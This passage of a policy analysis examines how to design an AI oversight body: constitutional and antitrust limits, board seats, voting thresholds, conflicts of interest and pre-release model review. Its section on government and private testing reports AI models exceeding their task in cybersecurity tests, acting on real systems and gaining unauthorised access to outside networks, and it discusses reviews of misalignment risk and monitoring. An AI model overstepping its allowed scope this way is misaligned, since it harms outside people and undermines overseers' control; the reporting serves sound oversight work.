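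The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, is by contrast part of the government for constitutional purposes, because Congress created it and the SEC appoints its members. Both sides agreed on its status in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). The Court accepted the SEC's power to appoint the members but objected to their double protection from dismissal. The SEC could remove a member only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could remove an SEC commissioner only for cause. The Court struck down the members' protection and let the PCAOB continue. The SEC could therefore dismiss the PCAOB's chair in 2021 without proving misconduct.

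Challengers can argue that a mixed body is unlawful whether it counts as private or governmental. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes the argument against FINRA this way: FINRA is either a private body without enough government oversight or a government body whose leaders lack valid appointments. An AI statute that gave four of seven seats to presidential appointees and three to people elected by developers would be especially vulnerable, since a court might well treat the body as part of the government and find that the three elected members held their seats unlawfully. It would be safer to choose one form, private or governmental, and follow all of its rules.

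*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, makes the choice more important. President Trump had dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, although the law allowed dismissal only for cause. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners like her. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

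Gadinis goes a little too far in concluding that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the decision likely covers commissions that wield executive power, including the power to sue in federal court, issue binding regulations and adjudicate claims. Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, though Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* also quotes him as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions".

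These exceptions leave room for a public institute that tests models and reports to Congress but can't punish anyone. Its director would have a fairly good claim to protection from removal, but the official who can block a model almost certainly would not.

*Slaughter* does not directly apply to a private body, because its directors are not federal officers. Thomas's July design lets the supervising agency veto board candidates but not dismiss sitting members. That design is therefore probably still lawful for a private body, but it would be much harder to defend for a body like the PCAOB. Judge Howell ruled two months before *Slaughter*, so FINRA's position is now less certain than her ruling suggests. Alpine could argue on appeal that FINRA's directors exercise executive power and that the SEC should be able to remove them at will.

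The president will still have a great deal of influence over a private body, because the delegation cases require the agency to control the body and *Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the people who run the agency. Strengthening public control therefore also strengthens the president's control. A statute can't remove this tension, but it can require written reasons and an appeal, and it can also let the private body publish its own findings when the agency overrules them.

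### Elected officials

In 1986 Congress agreed to lease Washington's two federal airports to a new regional authority. Legislators did not want to lose influence over the airports they used, so they required the authority to create a review board of nine members of Congress that could veto the authority's main decisions. The Supreme Court struck down the board in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). The Court reasoned that agents of Congress could not use the veto if it was an executive power, and that if it was a legislative power, Congress had to use it by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president.

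Virginia and the District of Columbia had set up the airports authority, so it was not a federal agency. The Court did not treat this as decisive, because Congress had demanded the board and chosen who could sit on it. Calling an AI body private would probably not make it lawful for a senator to vote on whether a developer may release a model. The Constitution also forbids members of Congress from holding federal office.

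Weakening the seat's powers may not help. After the 1991 decision, Congress gave the airports a new review board that could only recommend changes and delay decisions, and an appeals court struck down that board too in 1994. In 1993, the same court had ruled that two officers of Congress could not sit on the Federal Election Commission, even as nonvoting members, because their presence might influence the voting members.

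Members of Congress can sit on bodies that only study and advise, so Baird's proposed commission is legally safe. Congressional leaders can also appoint others to such bodies, as they did for most of the 9/11 Commission. The leaders can suggest candidates for a body with real power, as long as the president or agency head is free to ignore the suggestions.

The federal separation of powers does not bind state governments, so each state's constitution determines who can sit on its bodies. California's attorney general is an elected executive official who already enforces the law, so giving the attorney general a seat on SB 813's proposed commission did not put a legislator in an executive job.

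A state attorney general might be able to serve on a federal body, though voting on binding decisions would require a valid federal appointment. State law can also restrict such service. California's constitution, for example, generally bars a person from holding paid federal and state offices at the same time. It would be simpler to let state attorneys general enforce the federal law in court, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

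### Rivals who agree on release rules

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that agree to delay their next models limit what customers can buy, even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and told them to take the argument to Congress. A court would probably give the same answer to developers who argued that a race between them was dangerous.

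In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a state regulatory board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor can't be a competitor, and it must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to veto or change them. Six of the dental board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists also sold.

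The antitrust test is stricter than the constitutional test in one respect. In the delegation cases, courts mostly ask whether the agency has the legal power to reverse the private body. In *North Carolina Dental*, the Court said that the mere possibility of supervision is not enough. An agency that approved every AI standard without reading it might satisfy the Constitution and still leave the companies open to antitrust suits.

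For a federal body, courts ask instead whether Congress meant its regulatory system to displace competition law. Supervision also affects the answer. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The Court refused to shield the exchange from antitrust liability because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court did shield the exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC reviewed.

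Congress can avoid the uncertainty by writing an exemption into the statute. The exemption should cover only standards and release decisions that the agency has reviewed, and exclude agreements on prices, customers or pay. Hassabis's proposal that the body coordinate a slowdown needs such an exemption more than any other part of his plan.

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no antitrust exemption and no supervisor. Publishing a voluntary test carries fairly little risk. A 2004 law limits the damages that some standards organisations face, but it does not protect the companies that take part. The risk grows if members promise to withhold any model that fails, or if they use their votes to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit,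 which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that one of the steel companies could be held liable to a plastics maker.

### Statute, executive order or contract

| | Statute | Executive order | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it bind a developer that refuses to join? | Yes | Only under powers that an existing statute gives | No |
| Can it create levies and fines? | Yes | No | Only payments that members have agreed to |
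| Can it protect members from competition law? | Yes | No | No |
| How does it end? | Congress repeals it | A president revokes it | The term ends or members leave |

An executive order is quick, but the president can't use one to give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. President Biden's order of October 2023 used an existing law on defence production to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A president could have abolished the self-regulatory organisation in the draft order that stalled in August just as easily.

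An order also can't create a government corporation, because federal law requires specific authority from Congress to do that. In 1998, congressional auditors found that the FCC had exceeded its powers by having two corporations set up to run telephone subsidies. If an order instead creates a committee of outsiders to advise the government, another law generally requires balanced membership and open meetings. Open meetings would be a problem for a group discussing how a model might help build a weapon.

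A **contract** needs no politician's approval and, unlike the White House pact, is enforceable in court. Developers could agree to submit models for testing, obey an arbitrator and pay a fixed sum for each breach. Fixing the sum in advance is important because it would be hard to prove how much a skipped test had harmed the other members. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the developer that most needs oversight may refuse to sign. Government agencies can add some pressure by buying only from members.

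Only a statute can make oversight compulsory for everyone and keep it in place when the presidency changes hands. Developers could first set up a private body by contract, and Congress could later recognise it by statute, as it did with the racing Authority. This would help the body count as private under *Lebron*. The statute should let the agency recognise a replacement. The racing law names one corporation, so the FTC can't choose another if that one does its job badly.

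### The European limit

European Union law restricts delegation more directly. In *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), a steel company challenged a levy that private bodies had calculated on behalf of the European Coal and Steel Community. The Court of Justice ruled that a public authority may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, not discretion wide enough to make policy. The court relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014, when it let an EU financial agency ban short selling in emergencies because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions.

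Under the *Meroni* doctrine, a private European body could run a defined test and report whether a model passed, but it could not decide how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept. The AI Act follows a similar division. Private bodies draft technical standards, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal.

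## Choosing the board and its voting rules

The law leaves most of a board's design open, apart from constitutional limits on who can be a member and who can appoint one. A drafter must decide how many people sit on the board, where they come from, who chooses them and how many must agree to a decision. The choices below are for a board that adopts test standards, hires the chief executive and recommends penalties, while the supervising agency decides whether to block a model.

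### The number of seats

A small board can meet at short notice, but it can't include an expert on every danger. California's abandoned commission had seven seats, and the state's Chamber of Commerce thought seven people could not know enough.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds temporary experts to its advisory committees, which vote on whether to recommend a drug. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the 1,315 participants in 88 meetings were temporary members. The temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's later action in 87.5 percent of meetings and the permanent members' in 80.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI board could similarly invite a virologist to discuss a biological test. But visiting experts should advise without voting, because whoever invites them could otherwise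 influence a close vote.

An odd number of seats prevents ties only when every seat is full. FERC, the federal energy regulator, has five seats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)* (2025), all of FERC's seats were filled only 46 percent of the time between January 2009 and April 2025, and the commission was evenly split between the parties 29 percent of the time. The main causes of the vacancies were resignations and slow nominations and confirmations.

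### Which groups hold them

Industry members know which tests are practical, and companies may accept a standard more readily if they helped to write it. But companies also have an interest in standards that are cheap to meet or that cost their rivals more. FINRA gives 10 of its 22 board seats to industry, 11 to public members and one to its chief executive, so the public members need one more vote for a majority.

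The American National Standards Institute, which accredits the organisations that write many voluntary American standards, has traditionally used a stricter limit for committees that write safety standards. No single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats (ANSI, 2025). The rules also forbid inventing categories to get around the limit. An AI statute needs a similar ban, since a chip supplier, a cloud company and a start-up that a developer has invested in could all claim to be separate interests.

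Seats for workers and civil society could bring in people who notice different things. *Public Members*, an article about medical boards, describes a Virginia case in which a doctor's mistake left patients without enough pain relief. The public members were much more shocked than the physicians on the board, who did not think it was a terrible mistake. One board member, who said the public members often "pulled the board back to this planet called Earth," helped persuade the legislature to raise their number from 2 of 17 to 4 of 18.

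A statute that reserves board seats for workers should specify which workers it means. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that the people who build AI are the best experts on its risks, and wants each company to have a second board, made up of workers, with a veto over its main strategic decisions. But on an oversight body, a developer's employee would be an industry member, however critical of the employer. A union for people whose jobs AI threatens is independent of the developers, but it has no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

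The usual objection to reserving board seats for interest groups is that their representatives bargain when they should judge evidence. The National Organic Standards Board, which advises the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), reserves seats in this way. USDA's *National Organic Program Regulations; Section 610 Review* lists four farmers, two handlers, a retailer, three environmental experts, three consumer or public-interest members, a scientist and a certifier. Suppose that on a similar AI board, developers want a model to fail a biological test if it answers at least 40 percent of the questions correctly, and an advocacy group wants the threshold to be 20 percent. They could settle on 30 percent without any evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

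Bargaining is more reasonable when a question has no technical answer, such as which harms to study first. Since the board would mostly judge tests, unions and civil-society groups should nominate people with relevant knowledge but have no power to instruct or recall them. A nine-seat board could then have three industry members and six public members, of whom three are technical experts and three are chosen from these groups' nominees.

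### Do public members change decisions?

*Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) examined 65 American medical boards in four years between 1993 and 2003. It compared each board with itself over time, so that permanent differences between states would not distort the results. Raising the share of members from outside medicine had no statistically significant effect on how often a board disciplined doctors. An earlier study by Dolan and Urban, using data from 1960 to 1977, had found that outside members increased discipline.

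The later result provides little evidence about boards with a public majority, because the sample included none. On most boards, outsiders held between 10 and 30 percent of the seats. The study also counted punishments without assessing whether they were deserved. It did find that each additional full-time employee per 1,000 doctors increased disciplinary actions by about 4 percent, and that boards that could act without consulting the rest of the state government took 23.5 percent more.

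Research on company directors is also mixed. *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988), by Michael Weisbach, studied 367 companies and found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), by Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, examined 934 large companies and found no evidence that greater board independence improved performance. Independent members apparently help with some unpleasant decisions, but a public majority does not guarantee good oversight.

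### Who appoints

Whoever draws up a shortlist can have more influence over an appointment than whoever chooses from it. Slivinski reports in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* that governors in dozens of states must pick some members of occupational licensing boards from a list written by the profession's association.

A board that chooses its own members is protected from politicians but tends to choose people like those already on it. FINRA's board selects public members from candidates recommended by a nominating committee, which must have at least as many public members as industry members. In *FINRA Governance Review*, a report for lawyers who represent investors against brokers, Stoltmann and Edwards warn that one public member who sympathises with the industry can therefore increase its influence over nominations. In 2007 Massachusetts regulators proposed that investors' and consumers' organisations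 help choose FINRA's public members.

A similar arrangement would suit a private AI body. Several universities, professional societies and public-interest groups could form an appointing panel, and the supervising agency could reject candidates who did not meet published criteria. If the body is part of the government, the Appointments Clause would limit the panel to recommending candidates.

**Elected officials** could hold seats, appoint members or review the board's work from outside. An official with a seat would have to answer for each vote, but few politicians have time to study test methods, and many would send a deputy. The official would also share responsibility for the board's mistakes, and so might be less willing to investigate them.

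Appointing members lets an elected official influence the board's general direction without deciding technical questions. But the official can choose loyalists, and seats can stay vacant for long periods, as they have at FERC. Dividing the appointments among several officials reduces the risk of a loyalist board but may prolong vacancies if the officials bargain over nominees.

It seems best for members of Congress to review the board from outside, so that it can revise a test without waiting for them. However, they may notice a bad standard only after it has done harm. Law and Hansen's result on autonomy also supports keeping politicians at some distance, although it concerns disciplining doctors, which is less political than regulating a handful of very large companies.

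### Terms and qualifications

Short terms keep members' knowledge current, which matters in AI, but a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Long terms reduce that pressure, but members' knowledge can become outdated. Members of California's commission would have served four-year terms and could have been reappointed. FINRA allows two consecutive three-year terms.

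Staggered terms prevent one appointer from replacing everyone at once. But if nine members serve six years each and three seats expire every two years, a president who made all the appointments would fill six seats in four years, enough to pass anything under a six-vote threshold. This is another reason to divide the appointments. A reasonable compromise is a single six-year term for public members and shorter terms for industry members, whose knowledge of current models goes out of date once they change jobs. Members should stay on for a limited time if a successor is late, as FERC's commissioners can.

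Qualifications for public members can be so strict that they exclude the outsiders a board needs, or so loose that they admit people who can't follow the discussion. *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards* (Wojcieszak, 2021) found that more than half of the public members had no measurable medical experience or background. ARPL argues the professions' side in *Role of the Boards*, objecting that replacing experts with public members leaves boards without essential knowledge. An AI statute could require public members to have experience in a relevant field, such as statistics, security, public health or safety regulation, without requiring them to have built a model. It could also give them a technical adviser who does not work for the industry.

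### Conflicts of interest

The best evidence on members' financial ties comes from the FDA. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the drug, members in these two groups would have chances of about 60 and 83 percent.

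Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties. The study can't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire experts who already like their products. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes other research in which conflicts rarely changed a committee's final decision. Both findings can be true, because a biased vote changes the decision only when the result is close.

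A board member who owns shares in every AI developer can still have a conflict of interest. The holdings may offset each other when the board decides whether to approve one company's product, but they do not when it votes on a test that would cost every company money. Public members should therefore have no financial ties to any developer. Industry members can vote on general standards but should take no part in matters that concern their own company or a direct rival. An ethics officer should decide disputed cases before the debate begins, so that nobody can disqualify an opponent just before a vote.

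### Quorum and voting thresholds

On a board with *n* seats where a proposal needs *t* votes, it takes *n* − *t* + 1 members to block it. For nine seats, three of them held by industry, this gives:

| Votes needed to pass | Members needed to block | Allies industry needs to block | Allies industry needs to pass its own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | None | 4 |

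On a nine-member board with three industry seats, a simple majority of five lets the board act quickly, but the industry members need only two allies to pass a weak standard. A threshold of seven means they need four allies, but it also lets them veto any standard by voting together. Six is probably the best threshold for standards, because the six public members can pass one without industry if they all agree. Five votes are enough for routine business.

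Recusals can upset this balance. If the rule requires six votes out of all nine seats, a recusal has the same effect as a no vote. If one public member steps aside, only five remain, so the three industry members can block the proposal alone. Vacant seats have the same effect and, judging by FERC, may be more common.

Requiring three fifths of the members who are eligible to vote works better here than requiring two thirds, because three fifths means six votes when nine members are eligible and five when eight are. Two thirds would require six votes in both cases, since two thirds of eight is 5.33, which rounds up to six.

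| Who steps aside | Six votes out of all nine seats | Three fifths of eligible members |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Industry needs one ally to block | Industry needs one ally to block |
| One public member | Industry can block alone | Industry needs one ally to block |
| One industry member | The other two need one ally to block | The other two need two allies to block |
| Two public members | Industry can block alone | Industry can block alone |

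To cover a second recusal, the statute could require alternate public members to be appointed in advance, under the same rules as full members. It could set the voting threshold with this wording: "A standard passes if at least three fifths of the members eligible to vote on it approve. A vacant seat, or a member disqualified from the matter, does not count as eligible." Members who are absent or abstain would still count as eligible, so nobody could reduce the number of votes needed by staying away.

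ANSI's example of a voting rule is looser. More than half of a committee must vote, counting abstentions, and two thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. On a nine-seat board, two members could pass a standard if three others abstained and four didn't vote.

A quorum, the number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid, can also give a minority of members a veto. If the quorum were seven, the three industry members could block any decision by staying away. A majority of the eligible members would be a safer quorum. The SEC made a similar allowance for recusals in *Establishment of Commission Quorum Requirement* (1995). Its normal quorum is three, but two commissioners are enough if disqualifications leave only two available.

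### When the board can't agree

The effect of a voting threshold depends on what happens when a vote fails. The organic board must review each permitted synthetic substance every five years. Until September 2013, a substance needed a two-thirds vote to stay on the list, according to Agri-Pulse's *Organic advocates decry new USDA substance review protocols* (2013). The USDA then required a two-thirds vote to recommend removing it. With all 15 members voting, six could force a substance off the list under the old rule and keep one on under the new rule.

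USDA's *Sunset Review Renewal Process* defends the change by arguing that a minority should not be able to remove substances that businesses already use. Critics answered that the change would make bans much less likely.

The same choice arises for AI tests. If each test expired after a year unless six members renewed it, the industry members and one ally could abolish a test by voting no. An existing test should therefore stay in force until the board adopts a replacement. Some outdated tests would remain in use too long, but that is less dangerous than having no test.

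When a board's vote is tied, a proposal can take effect by default once a deadline passes. This happened at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) when its four commissioners split 2–2 over whether to hold a hearing on electricity prices from a New England auction. The consumer group Public Citizen and Connecticut officials sued, but FERC argued that the court could not hear the case because the commission had issued no order. Congress later changed the law to treat such a deadlock as an order accepting the new price, so that people can challenge the order in court.

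To prevent a model from clearing review in this way, an AI statute should require the staff to send their test results to the supervising agency by a fixed date during the waiting period, even if the board has not agreed on a recommendation.

### How public members drift towards industry

A board can keep the same number of public seats while the people in them become closer to the industry. Nguyen and colleagues call this "composition drift", and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A board looks for experienced candidates, most of whom have worked in the industry. A member with no ties may later join a company's board, or a charity they run may accept a donation from one.

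According to Stoltmann and Edwards, the man who became FINRA's chairman in 2017 had first joined its predecessor's board as an industry member. The board reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as "public" in 2006, although he worked for the same insurance company throughout. He had served for about 14 years, despite the limit of two consecutive terms.

FINRA's by-laws did not define the "material business relationship" that disqualifies a public member. *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts* (Waddell, 2017) reports that investor lawyers counted six of 13 current and recent public members who appeared to have conflicts. These lawyers earn their living by suing brokers, and a FINRA spokeswoman defended the public members, according to InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest*. But a difference of opinion about one person's independence does not easily explain the reclassification.

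Indirect ties to industry are harder to see. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings of FDA committees from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The true figures are probably higher, because some organisations do not publish their donors. The study does not show whether these ties changed any votes.

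An AI board could have the same problem with university laboratories and advocacy groups that accept developers' money. Several signs should prompt an investigation:

- A member moves from an industry seat to a public seat without changing jobs.
- Disclosures list a member's employer but omit the donors to organisations the member helps to run.
- More public members come from developers, or leave to work for them, than in earlier years.
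- Members stay after their terms have ended.
- A public member sides with industry in nearly every split vote. (The member may simply agree with industry on the merits, so this sign is weak on its own.)

On the nine-seat board, a single public member who has drifted gives industry the ally it needs to block a standard.

Someone outside the board must check for these signs, because courts may refuse to. Two organic farmers sued after the Agriculture Secretary gave office employees of agribusinesses seats reserved for people who own or operate organic farms. According to Justia's *Cornucopia Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2018), an appeals court dismissed the case because the farmers could not show a personal injury that a ruling would remedy. The supervising agency may not check either. The SEC told congressional auditors in 2012 that it had checked whether FINRA's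 board had the right mix of members, but had not examined conflicts or recusals.

The statute should therefore require the agency to review all public members' ties each year, including donations to their organisations, and publish what it finds. A member who no longer qualifies should lose the seat but be able to appeal, so that the agency can't use the review to remove its critics.

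## Getting access to models and acting on test results

If the waiting period before release were 30 days (the upper limit in Hassabis's plan), the mixed body's staff and the supervising agency might run a review as follows.

| Step | Day | What happens | Choice for the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0 | The developer reports a new model and hands over its own test results | What counts as a new model, and whether internal use counts |
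| Access | 0–2 | Testers receive the model and internal records | Whether the law guarantees access or the two sides negotiate it |
| Tests | 2–18 | Staff test the model with its safeguards on and off | Who is responsible if a test goes wrong |
| Draft finding | 19 | Staff send it to the developer and the agency together | Whether the agency sees the first draft |
| Company's answer | 19–23 | The developer corrects errors and offers fixes | Whether it can remove anything |
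| Decision | By 30 | The agency allows, restricts or blocks the release | Whether the finding is advice or can lead to a binding block |
| Monitoring | After release | The developer reports incidents, and staff repeat some tests | Who can order an emergency stop |

The 30 days should start only when the developer has handed over everything the law requires. Otherwise a developer could send an incomplete file and use up the testers' time.

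### What triggers a review

Developers update their models often, so a statute has to specify which updates count as a new model. A threshold of computing power is simple, but it can miss a small change that removes a safeguard. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests requiring developers to publish new test results when they release a model that is materially more capable in one of Amodei's four areas of risk, or a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. This covers the right cases but lets the developer judge what is "material". A statute could instead require notice of every significant update and let the body's staff choose which ones to test.

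The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before the developer has finished training it.

In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system for giving security agencies early access to AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models the order covers. They then ask participating developers for access up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners". Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether the order covers its model.

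It makes sense to count from the first limited release. Gadinis recounts that Anthropic released its most capable model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April and didn't widen access until July. A review that began shortly before general release would have come months after outsiders started using the model.

Rules also need to cover internal use, because a model can do harm before customers have it. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar notes that OpenAI quarantined an internal research model after an incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. A review triggered by public release would not have covered that model. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than testing a single model when it is released publicly.

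Anthropic's framework requires a risk report at least every six months, which would cover any internal model substantially riskier than those the company sells. But six months is a long time at the current pace of progress, so a better rule would also require immediate notice when a developer starts using a substantially more capable model internally.

### What the British and American institutes have done

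Government testers in both countries have worked mainly by agreement with the developers, but have still found serious problems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre, then called CAISI, had found two unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Voluntary access works well in such cases, because the developer wants to know about the flaw and can repair it with little effort, but it is less reliable when the finding would delay a launch.

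Britain's AI Security Institute has had enough access to test a model without its usual safeguards, which gives a better idea of what a thief or a rogue employee could do with it. Testing without safeguards is also more dangerous. In one such test, the institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report in August and no longer enables internet access by default.

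Private testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

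An AI statute should set safety rules for the tests as well as for the models. It could require testers to isolate the model by default, have someone else check the isolation, and keep network logs. It should also settle in advance whether the developer or the tester pays for any damage, since otherwise each will have a reason to blame the other.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's experience with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what a private evaluator can learn by negotiation. In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They had only the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither.

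The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these made Jurkovic and colleagues even less confident in its monitoring. They thought it was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

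Another METR team had much better access for its November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

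| METR's review | Access | Company's control over publication | What the company withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February–March 2026 | Their most capable internal models | Companies could redact | Nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, apart from gaps noted in the report |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact | Nothing |
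| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The evaluators with the best access could publish the smallest share of their important evidence, probably because they had seen more information that Anthropic wanted to keep from its rivals. METR partly made up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An AI statute could require such a table, which takes little work to produce and shows readers what is missing.

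Access to private material can also correct a misleading public statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

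Legislators, like the public, have been unable to see the evidence. In late November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### Anthropic's proposal on evaluators

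Anthropic's June framework would give evaluators stronger rights than METR had in October. Besides getting access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, an evaluator would be entitled to reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. It could not disclose confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review.

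These terms would rule out a veto over a whole review. They might not have changed the November report much, because they protect confidential information, including intellectual property and a model's size, cost and architecture. Under the framework, outsiders should also be able to follow most of a company's reasoning about risk from public information. Anthropic has not explained how to meet that goal when the most useful evidence is commercially sensitive.

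In October Anthropic began giving METR what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. This is generous for a voluntary arrangement, but Anthropic could presumably end it, and other developers have no duty to copy it.

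A statute should guarantee similar access at every frontier developer and take the final decision on redactions away from the company. The evaluator would send the full report to the supervising agency. The developer could mark passages as trade secrets, and the agency would decide which to remove from the public version. A small group of legislators could read the full text in confidence.

Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their evaluators.

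### From draft finding to decision

A developer should see a draft finding before it becomes final, since testers make mistakes and some problems have quick fixes. But the company may negotiate the criticism away. METR (2026) handled this risk well in March, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model both before and after the company revised it. METR published both reviews, described the differences, and recommended that readers look at the first. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, after finding that part of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

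An AI body could do the same by keeping the draft, the company's answer and the final finding together on file. The agency would then know whether a criticism disappeared because it was wrong, because the company fixed the problem, or because somebody gave in.

Besides approving or refusing a release, the agency could limit it to selected users or require the developer to strengthen a safeguard first. It is harder to decide whether the agency should be able to block a release at all. Quartz (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 does not make review mandatory. Advice is not enough if the developer disagrees about the danger or fears losing customers to a rival.

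Anthropic's framework offers legislators several options for a stronger power. In one of them, an agency could act only in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

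The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under the strictest option, it would have to go to court for each of these and could not rely on its own assessment of risk.

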